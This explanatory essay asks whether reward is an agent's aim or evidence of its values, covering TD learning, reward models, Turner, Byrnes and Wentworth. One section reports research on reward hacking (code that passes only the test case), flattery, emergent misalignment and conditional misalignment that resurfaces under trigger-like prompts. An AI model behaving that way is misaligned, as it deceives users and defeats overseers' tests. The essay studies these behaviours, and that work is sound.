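# What the values in a learned reward model correspond to, and whether reward is evidence of underlying values

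## What are a reward, a reward model and a value?

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent, either an animal or a computer program, learns to act well by trying things and receiving a number, called the reward, for how well they turned out. AI researchers use rewards to train programs, and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to describe how dopamine neurons fire. Companies that build chatbots train separate neural networks to produce the reward.

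On the usual account, reward is also what the agent is trying to get. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, describes the agent's objective as maximising the reward it accumulates over time. But reward might instead be evidence about something else that the agent or its designers actually care about, much as a thermometer reading is evidence about a fever. "Reward", "reward model" and "values" each have several meanings, which makes it hard to judge between these views, so this section defines the terms first.

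### A mouse, a tone and some cheese

In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx describes a mouse that hears a tone and then gets a piece of cheese. This example is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary.

The reward signal is the number the mouse's learning system receives from moment to moment, such as 1 when the cheese arrives and 0 otherwise. The reward function is the rule that assigns those numbers, for example 1 to cheese, 0 to a tone and perhaps −1 to an electric shock. The mouse has to learn the value function, which is an estimate, for each situation, of the total reward still to come. A situation can have a high value but no reward. Haas gives the example of making coffee, where grinding the beans probably isn't worth anything in itself but has a high expected value because it is a necessary step towards drinking the coffee.

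How does the mouse come to expect cheese when it hears the tone? The standard answer is temporal-difference learning, or TD learning. Write V(s) for the estimated value of the present situation, V(s′) for the value of the next one, and r for the reward that arrives in between. The learner computes an error,

δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s),

and adds it to the old estimate. At the start the tone means nothing to the mouse, so V(tone) = 0. Then the cheese arrives, so r = 1, and the mouse expects nothing further afterwards, so V(s′) = 0. The error is [1 + 0] − 0 = 1, and the estimate for the tone rises from 0 to 1. The next time round, the cheese is exactly what the mouse expected, the error is 0, and there is nothing left to learn. If the tone sounds and no cheese comes, the error is −1 and the estimate falls.

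Practical versions of the rule add a discount, which makes later rewards count for less, and a step size, which makes each correction partial. With a step size of 0.1 and no discount, the estimate for the tone would rise to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and gradually approach 1.

The method is powerful because it can learn at moments when no reward arrives. Suppose a light now comes on before the tone. When the tone follows, r is 0, but V(tone) is already 1, so the error is [0 + 1] − 0 = 1 and the light gains value too. In Haas's example, Monday's forecast gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday and Tuesday's gives 60%. A TD learner lowers the Monday estimate on Tuesday, without waiting for Saturday.

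There is decent evidence that brains do something like this. People often call dopamine the brain's reward signal, but its short bursts look more like δ than like r. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025) summarises the classic findings: dopamine neurons in trained animals respond more strongly to an unexpected reward than to an expected one, they respond to cues that predict reward, and their activity drops when an expected reward fails to come. In the paper's own experiment, mice smelled an odour and, on 75% of trials, received pulses of light that activated their dopamine fibres directly, in place of a natural reward. Over training, dopamine activity in five mice began to rise at the odour and dip when the stimulation failed to arrive, as the TD equation predicts. The effects were small, about 5% of the response to an unexpected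 drop of water, and the paper acknowledges that the TD interpretation is still debated.

A program's r comes from a reward function written by a researcher, but an animal has nobody outside it to assign rewards. Haas reports an argument by Juechems and Summerfield, who call this the paradox of reward. They argue that the taste of an apple is a sensation like any other, and the animal itself has to work out what that sensation is worth. Evolution may have built mechanisms that turn certain sensations into reward. People may also generate reward by measuring their distance from goals they have set themselves, such as getting married. Haas stays neutral on the mechanism. De Font-Reaulx uses the puzzle to introduce the evidential reading, on which reward signals are evidence about what the mind is aiming at, rather than the aim itself.

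### Two things called a reward model

Chatbot developers have no rule that scores helpfulness, so they collect judgements. People, or sometimes another AI system, pick the better of two replies to the same request. Developers then train a neural network, called a reward model, to give preferred replies higher scores, and they use its scores to train the chatbot. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward model as a proxy for human preferences.

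A reward model's scores, and the features inside the network that produce them, may not simply represent human preferences. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), in the most common design only the difference between two scores predicts which reply people would prefer; a single score has no probabilistic meaning of its own. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian and colleagues (2026) found that reward models built on Meta's Llama language models leaned towards "agency" (roughly, getting ahead), while those built on Google's Gemma leaned towards "communion" (roughly, getting along). The gap persisted when the preference data and the training procedure were identical, so at least part of what these networks score must come from somewhere other than the people who made the judgements.

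"Reward model" can also mean an agent's internal model of reward, which is its own account of what produces the rewards it receives. Unlike the trained network, which produces rewards, an internal model is the agent's attempt to explain rewards that come from elsewhere. Dreamer, a reinforcement learning program that learns a simulation of its environment and practises inside it, contains a simple example. The component that *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) lists as the "reward predictor" forecasts the reward from the simulation's current state.

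Dreamer's component only predicts a number, whereas people seem to use their rewards to infer what they value. Someone who enjoys an afternoon of teaching may conclude that she values teaching, and so treat the enjoyment as the product of something stable about herself. After a drug rush, the same person may conclude that a chemical interfered with her rewards and that she has learned nothing new about her values. The essay *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* proposes that human brains treat reward signals as evidence about values. An internal model of this kind includes values as a source of the rewards, which raises the question of whether those values exist.

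Usage is even messier than this. *Reward Function Design*, a set of notes on reinforcement learning and AI safety, mentions "learned reward model" as another name for the value function, which is the mouse's V, an estimate of future rewards. A value function need not include any explanation of why those rewards occur.

### What "values" leaves out

The terms "value function" and "values" are similar mostly by accident. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates future reward, whereas a person's values, in the sense used here, are what she ultimately cares about. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that identifying values with either the expected value of actions or the intrinsic reward of outcomes gives an incomplete picture.

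Three other candidates are easier to measure: stated preferences, which a person reports; revealed preferences, which an observer infers from the person's choices; and pleasure. A woman might tell her friends that health matters to her more than almost anything, but order chips most evenings and enjoy them. All three bear on what she cares about, but her stated preference conflicts with the other two, so at least one must be a poor guide.

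Any of them can fail. People repeat what their social circle expects of them and realise years later that they never meant it. Choices reflect habit, ignorance and the options available. Economists have often been content with choices anyway. Haas explains that neoclassical economics treats people as if they maximised an internal value function, while neuroeconomists make the stronger claim that the brain actually assigns values to options. Pleasure can also be a poor guide, since many people refuse an addictive drug precisely because they expect it to feel good. *Reward Function Design* adds that some people with an addiction in effect edit their own reward function by taking medication such as naltrexone.

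*We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* draws the same distinctions and treats all three as proxies. On its account, a person's values are a high-level structure in the mind, which the proxies usually track well enough but sometimes track badly. A sceptic can reject this, since there may be nothing left once we set aside what people say, do and feel. But if the account is right and reward is evidence of values, then reward is evidence of something nobody observes directly.

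### Inferring what nobody can see

A parent who wants to know whether a child has a fever can't see the child's core temperature, the temperature deep inside the body, and has to rely on a thermometer. Statisticians call the core temperature a latent variable, meaning a quantity they don't observe and have to infer from ones they do. *The diagnostic accuracy of digital, infrared and mercury-in-glass thermometers*, a review of 46 studies, found that thermometers used on the outer parts of the body tend to read low, by up to a degree Celsius, and that random error can add about another degree.

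Bayes' rule gives the strength of the inference:

P(fever | high reading) = P(fever) × P(high reading | fever) ÷ P(high reading).

The denominator is the total probability of a high reading, with or without a fever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* points out that the rule is useful for reasoning from effects to causes, because it is often fairly easy to find out how probable an effect is when the cause is present and when it is absent.

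*Forehead or ear temperature measurement cannot replace rectal measurements* reports that 39% of 995 children referred to a hospital department had a fever. In *Fever detection in under 5 children in a tertiary health facility*, an infrared ear thermometer gave a high reading for 87.3% of children with a fever and a normal reading for 96.5% of those without one. The studies involved different children, so combining them is only an illustration. Of 1,000 such children, 390 would have a fever, and about 340 of those would get a high reading. About 21 of the 610 without a fever would also get a high reading. So about 340 of the 361 children with a high reading, or 94%, would have a fever.

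Now suppose the child is at home and seems well, and that only 2% of such children have a fever. Given the same reading from the same thermometer, the probability of a fever is about 34%. How much evidence should change someone's estimate depends on how reliable the evidence is, but the final estimate also depends on how probable they thought a fever was before the reading.

The strength of evidence also depends on rival explanations. If the child in the hospital example has just been lying with the measured ear against a hot-water bottle, and the heat alone would produce a high reading eight times in ten, the probability of a fever drops from 94% to about 44%, not far above the 39% it was before anyone took a temperature. Statisticians call this explaining away. Once one cause of an observation is known to be present, the observation is weaker evidence for the others.

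Wireheading is raising the reward signal directly instead of bringing about what evolution or a designer set the signal up to track. For example, a mouse would be wireheading if it kept pressing a lever that stimulated its dopamine fibres instead of eating the cheese in front of it.

Inverse reinforcement learning is a related method that infers a reward function from observed behaviour. For example, an observer who watches a mouse cross a freezing floor to reach some cheese might infer that, for this mouse, the cheese outweighs the cold. On the evidential reading, we instead start from the rewards themselves and try to infer the values underlying them.

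In Bayesian terms, the possible sets of values correspond to fever and no fever, and the rewards correspond to the thermometer readings. One weakness of the analogy is that there is no agreed standard for values. Researchers could work out that the thermometer catches 87.3% of fevers only because they also took the children's rectal temperatures, which doctors accept as a standard. Anyone who claims that reward is evidence therefore also needs to say what it is evidence of and how good that evidence is.

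## Is reward what an agent aims at, or evidence about it?

Textbooks on reinforcement learning usually treat reward as the agent's aim. Sutton and Barto's textbook, quoted in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024), describes an agent as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". This is the constitutive reading. On the evidential reading, reward is only evidence about the agent's aim. Some AI researchers accept neither reading. They think reward shapes an agent during training, and that the trained agent may not pursue it at all.

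### The textbook reading

Some of the constitutive reading's appeal comes from a broader idea, the reward hypothesis, which is that any goal can be treated as maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives. If this is true, a designer who wants a program to play Go, or a robot to keep a room tidy, only has to find the right number.

Abel and colleagues think this works for some goals and not others. They rely on a result by Bowling and colleagues that a standard reward function can reproduce a person's preferences among outcomes if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, and the fifth concerns timing. One of the five, completeness, requires that for every pair of outcomes, the person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Someone who finds happiness and justice incomparable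 violates this axiom.

Another axiom, independence, rules out some common attitudes to risk. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people would take a certain $1 million over a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people would also take a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. An agent that assigns a number to each prize and maximises the expected number can't prefer both.

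Even where the hypothesis holds, it is a claim about what a designer can express in rewards. Even if a reward function captures tidiness perfectly, the robot it produces might care about tidiness, the colour of the floor, or nothing. The TD equation provides a better argument for the constitutive reading. In that equation, the reward r corrects the estimate V, and V estimates the expected total of future r. An agent that picks whatever has the highest V is therefore, in a fairly plain sense, pursuing reward.

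### De Font-Reaulx's puzzle

De Font-Reaulx accepts this account of the standard algorithms but thinks it doesn't fit people and animals, because no single thing in us could be both what teaches us and what we ultimately aim at. What teaches us has to be simple enough for an innate mechanism to produce. A newborn's brain can respond to sweetness, but presumably not to fairness. What we ultimately aim at has to be rich enough to explain why people devote their lives to science or to their children. He calls this the puzzle of reward and argues that each of the two obvious solutions meets only one of these demands.

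Nativists hold that reward is the innate signal that food, sex and bodily harm trigger, and that everything else, such as a $20 bill, matters to us because it predicts that signal. De Font-Reaulx objects that this view turns love and science into means of getting more of the signal, which is an old complaint against the view that people pursue only pleasure. He also objects that, if the signal were the goal, the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produced it. But we treat habits like compulsive doomscrolling as a problem, and can sometimes stop when we think about it.

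A nativist can reasonably reply that three hours of doomscrolling cuts into sleep and probably harms friendships, so an agent that cared only about its total lifetime reward might also put the phone down. It is harder for the nativist to explain someone who would refuse the button even if it guaranteed more reward than any other life. Many people say they would refuse, but their answers to a hypothetical question are fairly weak evidence about how their brains work.

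The goal-based view, which de Font-Reaulx associates with Juechems and Summerfield among others, holds that reward is the achievement of goals people have acquired, such as proving the Goldbach conjecture. This makes reward rich enough to be worth pursuing, but it doesn't explain how people acquire the goals. If they learn them, they need some target to show which goals are worth having, and on this view goals were supposed to provide that target. De Font-Reaulx also thinks that goals like this are too unlike calories to play the same role in learning. An animal can learn from hunger and food several times a day, while a mathematician will prove the Goldbach conjecture at most once. A defender could reply that we start with a few innate goals and build the rest from them, but then nativism would be right about those first goals.

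His own solution is to give the two jobs to different things. Reward signals stay innate and simple, and they drive learning. The target is what he calls basic value, a hidden quantity that the mind represents and tries to estimate. He compares this to seeing. Light from a tree reaches the retina, and the brain uses the pattern to represent how far away the tree is. The retinal signal changes the representation, but the representation is about the tree's distance, not the retina. In the same way, the taste of cheese produces a reward signal, which changes the mouse's estimate of the cheese's basic value.

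If reward is evidence about what an agent aims at, people can revise their estimate of what they value without receiving any new reward. In de Font-Reaulx's example, someone wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories and then wants it less. People can also discount a signal. Someone who knows how an optical illusion works can stop trusting her eyes about it, and de Font-Reaulx thinks an agent could treat manufactured reward the same way. Showing that the agent would therefore avoid wireheading takes more argument.

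The doughnut example doesn't prove much, since a textbook agent could also learn from the label that eating it now leads to less reward later. A better test would use information that casts doubt on past rewards without changing future ones. Suppose you learn that someone slipped a stimulant into your drink at the best party of your life, and will do the same at every party you attend. You can still expect future parties to be just as rewarding. If you still think less of parties, you were estimating something other than reward.

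The comparison with sight is weakest on accuracy. Anyone can check a judgement of distance by walking to the tree, but De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether anything makes a value estimate accurate. He defines basic value only by its role in the mind, as a quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size. His example is a man called Kurt, who optimises for holiness. We could explain everything Kurt does in terms of holiness even if nothing in the world were holy. De Font-Reaulx takes this to show that his account doesn't commit him to values existing outside the mind. But if reward is evidence, it can mislead, and it is hard to see what it could mislead Kurt about if nothing makes his estimates accurate or inaccurate.

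Basic value, like reward, is a single number, so someone who thinks that happiness and justice are incomparable has the same objection to de Font-Reaulx's view as to the reward hypothesis.

### A model with a hidden parameter

The standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one situation to another, a reward function and a discount on later rewards. De Font-Reaulx changes one part of it, so that a hidden parameter θ fixes how much basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) the agent gets when it takes action a in situation s and ends up in s′. The agent never observes θ or u, but it does receive a reward signal o, whose probability depends on θ.

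The agent begins with a probability for each possible θ and updates by Bayes' rule after each step:

new P(θ) ∝ P(o | s, a, s′, θ) × old P(θ).

The agent then estimates a situation's value by averaging what the situation would be worth under each possible θ. The ordinary decision process is the special case in which the signal always equals the basic value and the agent knows this.

Here is a worked example with invented numbers. A woman has just started teaching, and θ is how much an afternoon of teaching is really worth to her, compared with an ordinary afternoon at 0. Beforehand, her beliefs about θ follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Each afternoon gives her a reward r = θ + ε, where ε is random noise, also with mean 0 and variance 1, from things like the weather and her mood. After n afternoons with an average reward of r̄, Bayes' rule gives

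best estimate of θ = n·r̄ ÷ (n + 1), with variance 1 ÷ (n + 1).

If her first afternoon gives a reward of 2, her estimate is 1, halfway between her starting guess of 0 and the reward, because she considers the two equally reliable. If four afternoons average 2, her estimate is 1.6, and if a hundred average 2, it is about 1.98.

Now suppose that the school serves free cake on teaching days, which adds a constant b to every reward. If she overlooks the cake, her estimate heads for θ + b. For instance, if θ is 0.5 and b is 1.5, her rewards will average about 2, and after a hundred afternoons she will be nearly certain that teaching is worth about four times what it really is. More afternoons will only make her more certain. (If every job came with the same cake, all of her options would look better by the same amount and her choice between them wouldn't change.)

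Suspecting that the cake affects her rewards helps her surprisingly little. Suppose she represents its effect by an unknown b, with the same bell curve she used for θ. The rewards are evidence only about the sum of θ and b, so even if they average 2 over infinitely many afternoons, her best estimate splits the 2 evenly. Her estimate of θ is then 1, with a variance of 1/2, the same as if she had trusted the signal after a single afternoon. To learn more about θ, she needs another kind of evidence, such as an afternoon of teaching with no cake.

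Does an agent have to do all this Bayesian reasoning? De Font-Reaulx says that it doesn't, because ordinary TD learning will find the right values as long as the signal is unbiased for one-step basic value:

E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ(s, a, s′).

The signal can be arbitrarily noisy on any one occasion, but its average for each kind of step must equal that step's basic value. He cites Dayan's 1992 convergence proof, which applies to learners that keep a separate estimate for every situation.

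The teacher example shows how close the two methods are. Suppose a learner starts V at 0, treats each afternoon as a separate episode, and corrects V by half of the first error, a third of the second, a quarter of the third, and so on. Four rewards of 2 then move V to 1, 1.33, 1.5 and 1.6. These are the same as the Bayesian estimates, even though the learner does not represent θ.

In De Font-Reaulx's own example of failure, θ is about healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. TD learning then never reaches the right values, because it gives sugary food too much credit every time. High-calorie food is also one of his standard examples of something that innately triggers reward, so if the condition fails there, the convergence result may not cover much of human life. His account would then depend mostly on the Bayesian version, in which the agent can reason about whether to believe its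 signals.

In a comment on *Reward Function Design*, de Font-Reaulx suggests why the distinction might matter in practice. An agent that doubts its reward signal should hesitate before doing anything irreversible, because it may later find out that it was wrong about what was valuable. Suppose the teacher can either sign a contract to teach for life or wait until she knows θ for certain and then decide. Before she has taught at all, signing is worth 0 on average and waiting is worth about 0.40. After one afternoon with a reward of 2, signing is worth 1 and waiting about 1.03, so the advantage of waiting has fallen from about 0.40 to about 0.03.

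A textbook agent that was unsure of its future rewards would also have a reason to wait. The two readings differ once the rewards are predictable. After a thousand afternoons of teaching and cake, a textbook agent knows what rewards it will get and has no reason to delay. The evidential agent that suspects the cake can predict its rewards just as well, but its estimate of what it cares about still has a variance of about 1/2.

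### Reward as a training force

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained agents won't generally be trying to get reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward.

His argument is easiest to see in REINFORCE, one of the algorithms he has in mind. It adjusts the weights w of a network that chooses actions:

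w ← w + α · r · ∇ log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to action a in situation s, and α is a step size. The last factor is the change in the weights that would make the action just taken more likely. The reward r only determines how far to move in that direction. The network never receives r as an input and does not have to represent it.

Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was computing at the time, which was presumably about rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns that the button exists and cares about rubbish, it has no reason to press the button, because doing so would only train it to press the button more. Turner thinks this is also roughly why most people don't wirehead.

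Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a red goal, training equally favours agents that want reward, agents that want to reach the goal and agents that want red things. Turner also argues that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who aim at it. People's use of contraception is an example.

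Theorems guarantee that some algorithms end up maximising reward, but Turner points out that these theorems require the agent to explore everything. A real agent that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself. If the theorems applied to people, you would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take a drug there, provided it was rewarding enough.

The essay was influential, but it covers less than its title suggests. Turner added a note in 2023 restricting it to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE. It applies less clearly to agents that plan using explicit estimates of future reward, as TD learners do. He also concedes that some people care about reward for its own sake, and guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather feel the pleasure of eating pizza without eating any than eat it and feel no pleasure.

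Turner had asked why an agent early in training would have any thoughts about reward for the training to strengthen. A language model could have them from the start, because it has read a great deal about reward before reinforcement learning begins. In 2025 Turner acknowledged that he hadn't appreciated this, and that training on human feedback may well strengthen such thoughts. He regards it as an empirical question.

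Turner and de Font-Reaulx agree that an agent needn't aim at reward, but they disagree about a person who has learned to love doughnuts. On Turner's account, sugar trained her to want doughnuts, and wanting them is now one of her values. On de Font-Reaulx's account, she may have made a mistake, because she took sugar as a sign of something it doesn't reliably indicate. Turner treats reward as a force that shapes values, and a force can't be misleading, so only the evidential reading allows that our rewards might have taught us the wrong values.

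### The exchange with Byrnes

Steven Byrnes, who wrote *Reward Function Design*, doubts that the distinction between constitutive and evidential rewards is useful. When de Font-Reaulx proposed it in the comments, Byrnes replied that by "reward function" he means whatever function occupies a particular slot in a reinforcement learning algorithm. How the trained agent relates to that function is then a question for computer science, and the answer depends on the algorithm. Given infinite time in a small world that the agent has fully explored, most algorithms produce an agent that maximises reward. Otherwise, he thinks, there is no such guarantee, and the agent might not even know about the reward function. He added that neither label fits the way people feel about their own innate drives.

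De Font-Reaulx answered that a reward function usually plays two roles. It determines what counts as success for the agent, and it signals whether the agent has succeeded. Byrnes was still confused, because "success" in AI safety normally means that the AI is doing what its programmers wanted, and he couldn't tell who was supposed to be interpreting the reward. He asked de Font-Reaulx to name an algorithm of each kind.

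De Font-Reaulx clarified that he meant success from the agent's own point of view. Standard TD learning is constitutive, because the same r is both the signal and what the agent estimates. An evidential algorithm would optimise for a hidden θ and receive r = θ + ε as a noisy observation of it. He didn't know of a well-known algorithm that fits this exactly, but suggested adapting Bayesian methods such as BOSS. He also mentioned cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine is uncertain about a person's reward function and tries to learn it. Byrnes hadn't replied as of July 2026.

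I think Byrnes is right that you can't find the distinction by looking at the reward slot.

The teacher's estimates were 1, 1.33, 1.5 and 1.6 whether she was inferring θ or just averaging her rewards. But de Font-Reaulx is right that the rest of the algorithm can matter. A program that stores a belief about θ and a model of how θ produces rewards can change its estimates when someone reports that the signal was faulty last week. A program that stores only a table of averages has no such belief to revise, and calling its rewards "evidence" adds nothing to the description. Whether reward is evidence therefore depends on what a given agent contains, and the exchange doesn't settle which kind of agent people and language models are.

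Byrnes's account of human reward raises a different problem for de Font-Reaulx. He thinks people can get reward just by thinking. For example, if you realise an hour late that a confusing remark was a compliment, you get the reward when you realise it. He proposes that parts of the brain learn to recognise things like other people's approval, and that these parts feed into the reward signal. If so, some reward signals aren't simple or innate, and they already depend on what a person believes. Treating them as new evidence would risk counting the same belief twice.

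### What language models take from training

In 2025, two groups independently found that they could change what a language model learned from bad examples by changing only the instructions attached to them. In this technique, which they called inoculation prompting, you take training examples whose replies show an unwanted behaviour and add an instruction that asks for that behaviour. You train the model on these examples, with the replies unchanged, and remove the instruction when you use the model.

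For a toy experiment in *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learns both habits and carries them over to other topics. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model kept the Spanish and almost entirely dropped the capitals.

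Tan and colleagues then turned to emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow bad habit starts misbehaving much more widely. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may express hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to code. They trained models on insecure code, cheating on tasks, or answers expressing odd tastes in art and music. In all three cases, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training substantially reduced the wider misbehaviour afterwards, though the models still picked up the narrow habits.

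The instruction's wording had to be relevant. For insecure code, an instruction that described the subtle errors worked, but a very similar one that left them out did not. In another experiment, the researchers first taught a small model that a character, Bob, speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. The effect was weaker in a parallel test with Alice, who used capitals.

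In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on four kinds of flawed training data. In one test, they trained Qwen 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on programming solutions that worked only for the test case in the prompt. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designer didn't intend. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote correct solutions more often than it had before training, even though every training example was a cheat. Unrelated instructions, such as avoiding the programming language C#, did much worse.

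The other three tests involved flattery, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Across the experiments, prompts that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to give better protection against it. The correlations were 0.57 for cheating (in a different model, Mixtral), 0.57 for flattery, 0.69 for toxicity and 0.90 for the reviews. The method could also be sensitive to wording. In the flattery test, changing "behave" to "respond" in an instruction to behave as if the user's answer were right made the instruction much less effective.

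These results could be read as support for the evidential reading, and Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by "explaining away" the apparent malice in the examples. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of assistants are malicious. A malicious assistant writes insecure code 90% of the time, whether or not it is asked to, while a well-meaning one does so 5% of the time unprompted and 90% of the time on request. Seeing an assistant write insecure code would then raise the probability that it is malicious from 10% to about 67% if the code was unrequested, but would leave it at 10% if the code was requested.

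But Tan and colleagues also give a more mundane explanation, which doesn't require the model to infer anything about malice. Training changes a model more when the model gives the right answer a low probability. For a single word, the push on the word's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. If the instruction raises p from 0.01 to 0.9, then 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.1. Training therefore changes the model less, and less of the change spills over into other situations.

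Neither explanation fits all the results. The prompts that Wichers and colleagues tried on Qwen 2 worked, even though none of them made the model cheat before training, so it isn't obvious why they would have made the cheating examples less surprising. Perhaps they raised the probability of cheating by too little to show up in the model's answers.

A more basic reason for caution is that both groups trained their models to imitate written examples and did not use reward. Reinforcement learning is a closer test, but there is less evidence from it. Tan and colleagues mention work by Azarbal and colleagues, who found that similar prompts can reduce the exploitation of flawed objectives in reinforcement learning. At Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used inoculation prompting in the reinforcement learning of production models, where the prompt can simply state that reward hacking is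 allowed on coding tasks. The same rewarded behaviour generalised differently depending on how it was framed.

More recent work suggests that inoculation prompting hides some of the bad behaviour instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models with inoculation prompts on three sets of bad examples: insecure code, obvious lies and a Hitler persona. The models behaved well on the usual tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if the new prompt was harmless or had the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own outputs and including written reasoning in the examples both reduced the problem, but neither eliminated it.

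The same thing can happen without any inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned on the standard questions. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the models to format their answers like code, the figures were 25.0% and 43.3%.

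This counts against the explaining-away account, at least in its simple form. If the model had learned that it wrote insecure code only because someone asked for it, an instruction with the opposite meaning shouldn't bring the bad behaviour back. It seems more likely that the model learned to behave badly in certain kinds of context, which it detects partly by their surface features. The experiments with near-identical prompts show that the instruction's meaning matters during training, but this fits both explanations.

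The results show that context affects what a model learns from the same behaviour, which Turner and Byrnes could accept. The results don't show that a model treats reward as evidence about a hidden quantity it aims at. Even if explaining away were the right account, the hidden variable would be the character of the assistant in the examples, and the inference might happen in the training process rather than in the model.

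A more direct test would use reinforcement learning to reward two habits equally, then tell the model that the scorer had been broken for one of them. An agent that treats reward as evidence should lose that habit without further training. But a chatbot might drop the habit because it interpreted this as a hint about what the user wanted, so the experimenters would also need to test how the model behaves when no one seems to have a preference.

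## Do people learn about their own values from reward?

People often say they were wrong about what they wanted. A woman spends ten years trying to become a barrister, becomes one and finds she doesn't much care for it. A man decides he kept up his religion mostly because his parents expected it. If they are describing themselves accurately, both had false beliefs about their own values, and something later gave them a reason to change those beliefs.

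John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, think this reason usually comes from reward. De Font-Reaulx reached a similar view by asking how an agent could both learn from something and aim at it. Wentworth and Lorell start from how people talk about themselves.

### The argument from being wrong

*We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (Wentworth and Lorell, September 2024) distinguishes learning from learning about something. Skin that rubs against a rake handle every day usefully adapts by growing thicker, but nothing in the skin represents the rake. A historian who reads an old letter and changes her mind about the date of a battle has a belief about the battle, and the letter is evidence for it. Wentworth and Lorell point out that a reinforcement learner may only be adapting, as the skin does. But someone who says "I thought I wanted that" talks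 as if they had a belief about what they wanted and revised it, as the historian did.

Beliefs need evidence, and it isn't obvious what could be evidence about values, because facts about the outside world don't settle what anyone should care about (the is-ought gap). It is also unclear what reward is for. The brain seems to have some kind of reward signal that shapes what people care about, but the signal isn't itself what they care about. Wentworth and Lorell resolve both puzzles by treating reward as evidence about values. In their account, people use reward to update their beliefs about their values as they would update any other belief.

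This "bridges" the is-ought gap only in a limited sense. The inference goes from one fact about a person (teaching felt good) to another (she values teaching), and leaves open whether she ought to value it. That is enough for a theory of how people learn about themselves.

The way people talk about their values is also weaker evidence than the essay suggests. One reader pointed out that people also say things like "I used to care a lot about football, but I don't any more", which describes a change in values rather than a discovery about them. Reward may also shape what people care about without being evidence of anything, as Turner argues.

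In January 2025 Wentworth added three facts that he thinks a theory of values has to fit. Reward during a person's life trains their values in some way. Yet most people don't wirehead, and say they want to stay away from heroin. And people come to value things that didn't exist while humans were evolving, such as sports cars, so evolution can't have supplied a fixed list. He proposes that the brain looks for a compact explanation of its rewards. If a person keeps feeling good around sports cars, and nothing else she values explains it, the simplest explanation may be that she values sports cars. The brain can attribute a rush from heroin to the drug rather than to her values.

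Wentworth says he knows of only one class of model that fits all three facts, which he credits to Everitt and Hutter, who formalized it. But Turner's account seems to fit them too, since rewards could train a person to care about sports cars and leave her with no reason to wirehead. Again, the difference is that only the evidential theory lets people treat some past rewards as misleading and correct for them.

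### Disgust at ant larvae

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate such a correction with escamoles, ant larvae eaten in Mexico. A man tries them without knowing what they are and enjoys them, so he raises his estimate of how much he values them. When he learns what they are, he pictures himself eating squirming larvae, feels disgusted and lowers the estimate. He then learns that they are very healthy. He feels nothing in particular, but he already believes that he values health, so he raises the estimate again without any new reward.

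Later he thinks about the disgust. He knows that he automatically recoils from putting insects in his mouth, and would have felt disgusted whether or not he had anything against escamoles. So he partly reverses the downgrade, even though he may still feel some disgust.

Here are some invented numbers for that last step. Before the man feels any disgust, he gives a probability of 0.30 to disvaluing the food and 0.50 to an insect reflex being active, and he treats the two as independent. Disgust has a probability of 0.9 if either or both are true and 0.05 if neither is. The chance that neither is true is 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35, so

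P(disgust) = 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.6025,

P(disvalue | disgust) = 0.30 × 0.9 ÷ 0.6025 ≈ 0.45.

The disgust has raised the probability from 0.30 to 0.45. Now he learns that the reflex was active. In that case he would have felt disgust nine times in ten whatever his values were, so the disgust tells him nothing about them:

P(disvalue | disgust, reflex) = (0.30 × 0.9) ÷ (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.9) = 0.30.

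If he had learned instead that he has no such reflex, the probability would have risen to about 0.89, because that would have ruled out the main rival explanation.

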